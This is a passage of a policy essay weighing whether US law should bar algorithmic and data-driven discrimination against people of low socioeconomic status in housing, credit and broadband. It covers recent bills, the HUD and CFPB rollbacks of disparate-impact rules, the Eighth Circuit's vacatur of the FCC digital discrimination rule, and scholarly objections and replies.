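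The later AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, comes closest to what Gilman wants. It lists source of income and income level as protected characteristics, and it covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. Congress used the phrase "income level" in its 2021 law on broadband access.

The AI bill's definition of income level excludes a person's ability to pay for the particular good or service on offer. A landlord could still reject someone whose income would not cover the rent, but a company would have to justify a score that screened out low-income people who could afford the flat. The exclusion deals with the most obvious objection to protecting income, though courts would have to decide how directly a credit score measures ability to pay.

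| Measure | Income level or SES | Source of income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC algorithm bill (2021, 2023) | Not listed | Listed | Neither version became law |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (2022) | SES, for testing only | Not listed | Did not pass |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Sensitive data, but not a protected trait | Not listed | Did not pass |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Not listed | Covered indirectly in housing | Repealed before it took effect |
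| AI Civil Rights Act (2024, 2025) | Income level listed | Listed | Not passed |

Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad state law on AI discrimination. Its definition of discrimination named a dozen traits, such as race, age and limited English, and added any other classification protected by state or federal law. Colorado's housing law already covered source of income, so the added phrase would have protected housing voucher holders, but it would not have protected people just because they were poor.

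Colorado replaced that act in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The new law requires transparency and documentation when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it gives those consumers certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the earlier act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A rejected applicant may learn more about how software affected the decision, but Colorado's ordinary civil rights laws will presumably determine whether the decision was discriminatory.

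Illinois's rule against AI discrimination covers only employment. Since January 2026, it has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, including by using postcodes as a proxy for them. Poor people are not a protected group, so an employer that used postcodes to avoid poor applicants would break the rule only if the practice also discriminated by race or another protected trait. Because of residential segregation, it often would.

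### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Gilman wrote when federal agencies still accepted that neutral practices could be discriminatory. In January 2023, the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement supporting the race claim against SafeRent. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

HUD's retreat began with enforcement. In August 2025, Springer's *NLIHC Joins Letter Opposing HUD Plans to Dismiss Housing Discrimination Cases* described reported plans to drop seven major disparate-impact cases, including some in which HUD had already found violations. HUD then told its staff to prioritise intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

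In January 2026 HUD proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) says the department wants courts to decide when a practice has an unjustified discriminatory effect. Williams's *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) reports that in August HUD proposed removing similar rules for housing providers that receive federal money, with comments open until 9 October. As of early December, HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule.

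Even a final rule would not end disparate-impact claims in housing, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. But tenants would lose HUD's standard three-step test, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, and would have to rely on the tests that courts have developed. They would also get less help from HUD, which matters to people who can't afford a lawyer.

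The CFPB's new credit rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Under it, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports. The effects test is another name for disparate impact.

The new rule weakens the only federal credit protection based on income. A lending model might not use information about whether applicants receive benefits, but might give lower scores to those whose accounts get one fixed deposit a month and hold little else. If that led it to reject many benefit recipients who would have repaid, they could previously have challenged the effect. Now they would need to show intentional discrimination, for instance that the lender used the deposit pattern to avoid lending to benefit recipients.

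Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and others sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

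A law of the kind Gilman proposes would therefore need to do more than add socioeconomic status to a list of protected traits. It would need to explicitly cover unintended effects, as the AI Civil Rights Act does, or an agency could interpret it as excluding them. It would also need to let individuals sue, since a federal agency might decline to enforce it.

States can still apply their own laws. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules for lenders, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and other areas, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

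Much of the remaining work falls to local non-profit organisations, which depend partly on federal grants. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says that attempts to cut their funding forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce services. These groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 housing complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. Reduced capacity could explain much of the fall, so the figures don't show that discrimination declined. HUD refused to share its 2025 complaint data with NFHA, the first such refusal since the annual reports began in 1996.

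## Objections to protecting socioeconomic status, and the replies

Legislatures may protect poor people from discrimination even though the Constitution does not require it, so the dispute over Gilman's proposal is mostly about whether such a law would be fair and workable. Some of the replies come from an earlier paper, *Socioeconomic Status Discrimination*, in which the legal scholar Danieli Evans Peterman proposed adding socioeconomic status to discrimination statutes on employment, housing, education, voting, credit and public accommodations (shops, restaurants and other places open to the public). Her plan is broader than Gilman's because it would also cover a landlord who turned a poor applicant away in person.

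### Poverty can change

One objection is that holding poverty against someone is less unfair than holding race against them, because people can escape poverty but can't change their race, and some are poor partly because of their own choices.

American law already protects traits that people can choose or acquire, such as religion, marital status and disability. Peterman argues that discrimination laws protect traits that attract pervasive and illegitimate social bias, whether or not people can change them, and that this reasoning applies equally to people born poor and people who become poor later. Foran (2022), in *Grounding unlawful discrimination*, also rejects immutability as a requirement. He argues that the law should protect a trait if it is generally morally irrelevant and if people who have it are widely treated as inferior. Sandra Wachter's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*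 gives immutability more weight, listing it and choice among the features that make groups worthy of protection.

Gilman thinks Americans exaggerate how much people's choices determine their economic position. In a talk for the *Data Privacy Seminar Series* at the University of Illinois, she warned that ignoring how technology maintains class divisions risks "pathologizing the poor" by blaming their situation on personal failings. Data systems also make poverty harder to escape. For example, an accurate eviction filing can count against a tenant long after she has found a good job.

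The objection is stronger when it concerns particular conduct. A landlord has good reason to care that an applicant skipped rent she could afford, but a credit score treats her missed payment like that of someone who had just lost a job. A disparate impact rule would let landlords keep using such records if they could show that the records predicted something relevant.

### Defining low socioeconomic status

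Peterman argues that SES raises the same practical questions as race, disability and age. The comparison with disability is fair, since courts read the definition of disability narrowly and Congress had to broaden it in 2008. Age is much easier to establish, because it requires only a date of birth.

In *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle* (2024), the political philosophers Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen prefer a broad idea of class that includes accent, tastes, social contacts and family background as well as income. They cite interviews with graduates of elite Indian universities, who sensed that employers asked about their families to find out whether they came from the middle or upper class. A definition based on current income would miss this kind of prejudice, because people's family background stays the same when their income rises.

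Gilman's proposal needs a narrower definition of socioeconomic status. Tenant scores don't usually take account of accents or parents' jobs, and a company can't test its score for class bias until it knows which applicants count as poor. An article in ELA Briefing (2022), a British employment law publication, suggests a starting point. Public bodies in Scotland and Wales must consider socioeconomic disadvantage in their major decisions, and this duty treats disadvantage as low income, low wealth, material deprivation or living in a deprived area. All four can be measured, although the duty doesn't ban discrimination.

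Legislators would have to choose how to measure socioeconomic status. Area would be the easiest measure for companies, which already hold applicants' addresses, but it would leave out poor households in rich neighbourhoods. The choice is awkward, though benefit agencies make similar ones when they decide who is eligible.

### Ability to pay

Landlords and lenders need people to pay them, so a law that stopped them from considering whether people can pay would be hard to defend. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen respond by distinguishing a homeless customer who can't afford what a shop sells from one who has the money but whom the shopkeeper refuses to serve, perhaps assuming he can't pay. They would ban only the refusal to serve the customer who can pay. They argue that charging everyone the market price expresses no view of anyone's worth, while turning away a person who can pay treats him as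 an outcast. They add that the law could exempt fair market prices, much as it lets employers justify some job requirements that would otherwise be discriminatory.

The distinction between judging a customer's ability to pay and treating her worse for being poor is clear in a shop, because she pays on the spot. But a tenant promises to pay for a year, and a mortgage borrower may promise to pay for thirty. Someone who can afford the first month's rent may still be more likely than a richer applicant to miss the ninth, because she has less savings to fall back on if she loses her job. A landlord who rejects her for that reason is doing both.

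Voucher holders are an easier case than a cleaner without a voucher, since the government covers much of their rent. If the cleaner's landlord requires an income of three times the rent, her discrimination claim would depend on how well that threshold predicts missed payments, and on whether a lower one would predict them nearly as well. A landlord who just copied the threshold from other landlords might struggle to defend it.

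### How far the principle reaches

Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen's main argument has three premises. They write of direct and indirect discrimination, which correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact:

1. The law should ban direct discrimination based on traits such as race, caste and sex.
2. If it should ban that, it should also ban direct discrimination based on socioeconomic class.
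3. Wherever the law should ban direct discrimination based on a trait, it should ban indirect discrimination based on that trait too.

The first two premises lead to a ban on deliberate class discrimination, and the third extends it to unintended effects.

They assume the first premise and support the second with four existing accounts of why the law should ban discrimination. Discrimination can keep a group in a lower social position, demean its members, deprive them of the opportunities and self-respect that a good life requires, or force them to consider other people's prejudices when making choices. All four can happen to poor people. A working-class student deciding whether to go to university, for instance, may have to consider how people there will react to her background.

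For the third premise, they draw partly on the history behind *Griggs*. Duke Power openly discriminated against Black workers in the 1950s, then introduced new tests on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect, with almost the same result. A ban that covered only direct class discrimination would leave similar room for proxies, including those in scoring software.

Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen's argument becomes difficult when they apply its conclusion to particular practices. Inheritance law favours children of rich parents, and employers who value unpaid internships favour applicants who could afford to work for nothing. Both practices might be unlawful if courts judged them as strictly as they judge practices that disadvantage women or racial minorities. Judges would then be deciding large questions of economic policy without an electoral mandate or much training in the subject. Steuwer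 and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that judges already face hard social questions in cases about race and sex. This is true, but protecting class would give judges many more such questions.

Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen worry most about the cost to employers. They quote the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's claim that "almost everything has a disparate impact based on class", so employers would have to justify nearly every hiring practice. They consider three solutions, find none fully satisfactory, and leave the problem unresolved. Making employers bear the cost would be expensive, because people's skills depend so much on their family background. Dropping the disparate-impact rule for class would mean protecting poor people less precisely because their disadvantages are deeper. Relaxing the standard for every trait would weaken existing protection against racism and sexism.

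Gilman's proposal avoids part of this problem. It covers only data and automated decisions, so it would not bring inheritance law before the courts. Fishkin's point still applies within those limits, since most of what goes into a credit or tenant score probably varies with income. But companies can test software more cheaply than a manager's judgement. They can remove one data point, rerun the same past applications, and see how many more poor applicants pass and how much accuracy the score loses.

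Impact claims are harder to apply to public benefits, because almost everyone who receives means-tested benefits is poor and nearly any cut falls mainly on poor people. If that were enough for the first step of a claim, courts would be reviewing welfare budgets. A narrower claim could compare how hard a government looks for fraud among benefit claimants with how hard it looks among richer taxpayers. Gilman's complaints about unexplained cuts fit better with due process, which doesn't require a comparison between rich and poor.

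### The broadband law

Businesses also object that discrimination rules slow innovation, because a company that has to justify unequal outcomes may decide not to launch a product. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen point out that the company's competitors would have to follow the same rules. Their reply addresses competition between existing products, but not the loss of products that every company decides not to launch.

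A federal law on internet access partly tests these practical objections. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 required the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, to adopt rules for equal access to broadband. The rules were to prevent "digital discrimination of access" based on income level, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin. Despite the similar name, the law covers who can get internet service and on what terms, not automated decisions about tenants, borrowers or anyone else.

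The FCC adopted its rule in 2023 by three votes to two. The rule covered unintended effects as well as deliberate discrimination, unless a company could show that technical or economic obstacles justified the difference. It applied to broadband providers, their contractors and anyone else who affected broadband access. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had challenged the rule, objected in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Appellate Decision Rejecting FCC Overreach* (2026) that it covered pricing, credit checks and marketing.

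Before the vote, the economist George Ford argued in *Will Digital Discrimination Policies End Discount Plans for Low-Income Consumers?* (2023) that the rule could hurt the people it was meant to help. He pointed out that the draft required comparable prices for customers at different income levels. Cox Communications then charged $49.99 a month for a service it sold to eligible low-income households for $30. Because the law protected "income level", and not low income specifically, richer customers could complain about the discount. Ford concluded that such plans were probably illegal under the draft.

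The FCC was very unlikely to punish companies for these discounts, which it had spent years pressing them to offer. But Ford was right about the wording, and some advocacy groups had asked the FCC to ban pricing based on income. A simple solution is to protect only people of low socioeconomic status, as disability law protects disabled people. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen suggest this kind of one-way definition to keep progressive taxes and anti-poverty programmes lawful. Gilman's phrase "low SES" already limits protection in this way. The AI Civil Rights Act's phrase "income level" could recreate the problem Ford identified unless the rest of the bill protects discounts.

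On 6 May 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule in *Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. Federal Communications Commission*. The three judges agreed that Congress had authorised the FCC to ban only intentional discrimination. They relied on the statute's phrase "based on" and its lack of language about effects, according to *Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. FCC* (2026), a summary by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had opposed the rule in court. On this reading, a provider discriminates based on income if it avoids an area because its residents are poor, but not if it lays cable only where digging is cheap, even if most of the homes it misses are poor.

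Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* compares the broadband law with older federal laws on employment and age discrimination. Those laws forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Supreme Court has read those words as covering effects. The broadband law has no such phrase. The FCC argued that Congress's instructions to "prevent" and "eliminate" discrimination were broad enough to cover effects, but the judges thought that these instructions did not change what counted as discrimination. They also gave the FCC's interpretation no deference, because the Supreme Court had ended such deference to agencies in 2024.

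The FCC still has to write rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules* (2026) quotes the court as leaving the agency with "an unfinished obligation" to facilitate equal access. New rules would probably cover only intentional discrimination by broadband providers. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the judges have left the FCC with "a tool that catches almost nothing". He thinks they misread Congress, which in his view wanted to address the effects of longstanding practices.

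The ruling is another reason for Gilman's proposal to cover unintended effects explicitly, perhaps by borrowing the phrase from employment law. A new statute should also name the companies that supply scores. The judges refused to extend the broadband law to businesses its text did not mention, and a screening company such as CoreLogic could argue that it was exempt for the same reason.

The episode provides little evidence about innovation. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the rule had made it harder for providers to bring service to more people, but his statement, *Carr Applauds Decision Overturning Biden-Era ‘Digital Equity Rules’* (FCC, 2026), gives no figures.

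### Race and class

Some left-leaning academics worry that protecting class would draw attention away from racism. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen, who heard this objection from colleagues responding to their article, reply that in the 1970s the legal scholar Owen Fiss feared that extending discrimination law to women and religious minorities would work against Black Americans. They argue that the extension did not dilute Black Americans' protection, and that recognising class would help courts deal with people who face prejudice for being both poor and Black.

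Peterman argues that challenging voter ID laws and bans on multi-unit housing as class discrimination might help build a multiracial coalition, because these policies hurt poor people of every race. That hope is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the question of funding. Fair housing groups have already cut services, and a new protected category would bring them more clients without adding lawyers.

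Peterman's constitutional argument is more distinctive. Some lawyers say that disparate impact rules about race are suspect because a company trying to avoid liability has to look at the race of the people it accepts and may change its decisions as a result. Courts apply their strictest review when government makes people act on race. Carr similarly complained that the broadband rule would have required companies to discriminate by race, gender or other protected characteristics, though gender is not on that law's list.

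A rule about class would largely avoid this problem. Laws that distinguish between rich and poor need to pass only rational-basis review, the lenient standard under which the parents in *Rodriguez* lost. That standard would make a statute protecting poor people easier to defend, because Congress could tell companies to examine their outcomes by income without raising the same constitutional question.

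### Laws in other countries

Some EU member states already protect grounds related to socioeconomic status. France has banned discrimination based on economic vulnerability since 2016. Ireland has been slower, although people there have called for such a ground for more than two decades, according to the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Policy Statement on Socio Economic Status as a ground of discrimination*.

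The limited evidence on laws against socioeconomic discrimination is not very encouraging. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen report that claimants use these laws much less than laws against racial discrimination, and that the laws have had hardly any impact. They suggest that one reason may be judges' discomfort with social policy. Another could be the cost of a lawyer, since the people these laws protect are the least able to pay for one.

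Given this record, protecting SES seems less likely to overwhelm businesses with lawsuits, but also less likely to do much for poor people. An American law on automated decisions might do better if it required companies to test and report their results by income, because claimants would then have the kind of evidence that is hard to get when a landlord or manager makes a private judgement.

### Individual claims and broader remedies

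One objection is that a successful discrimination claim can win someone a flat or compensation, but doesn't build housing or raise benefits. In support, Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen think that several states probably did more harm to poor Americans' health by refusing to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, than doctors did by discriminating directly. Those states refused even though the federal government offered to pay the full cost for new members at first, and 90% later. Gilman presents her proposal as one step among others, which is a fair answer as long as campaigners and legislators don't treat it as a substitute for spending.

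Gilman's 2025 housing article discusses remedies that don't depend on a tenant winning a discrimination case: record sealing, limits on the data landlords may use, and portable screening reports.

Sealing the case at filing would have helped Randy Dillard most directly, because he would not have had to prove anything about later landlords' motives or software. Sealing works only if screening companies also delete their copies.

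Limits on data apply to every applicant in the same way. For example, a state could forbid landlords to consider eviction cases that the tenant won, or credit history when a voucher covers most of the rent. Such rules are easier to follow than a general ban on class discrimination, because landlords know in advance which records to ignore. But landlords can switch to other data, whereas a court hearing a disparate impact claim based on socioeconomic status would examine overall rejection rates, whichever data produced them.

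An applicant buys a portable report once and shows it to several landlords, which saves her repeated fees. She could also check the report for mistakes before any landlord saw it. But landlords would have to accept it, and each of them would still see an accurate eviction filing.

None of these measures would help the cleaner much, because her obstacle is her wages, not her records. She would need a limit on income requirements, a rent subsidy, or a discrimination law that made the landlord justify the requirement.
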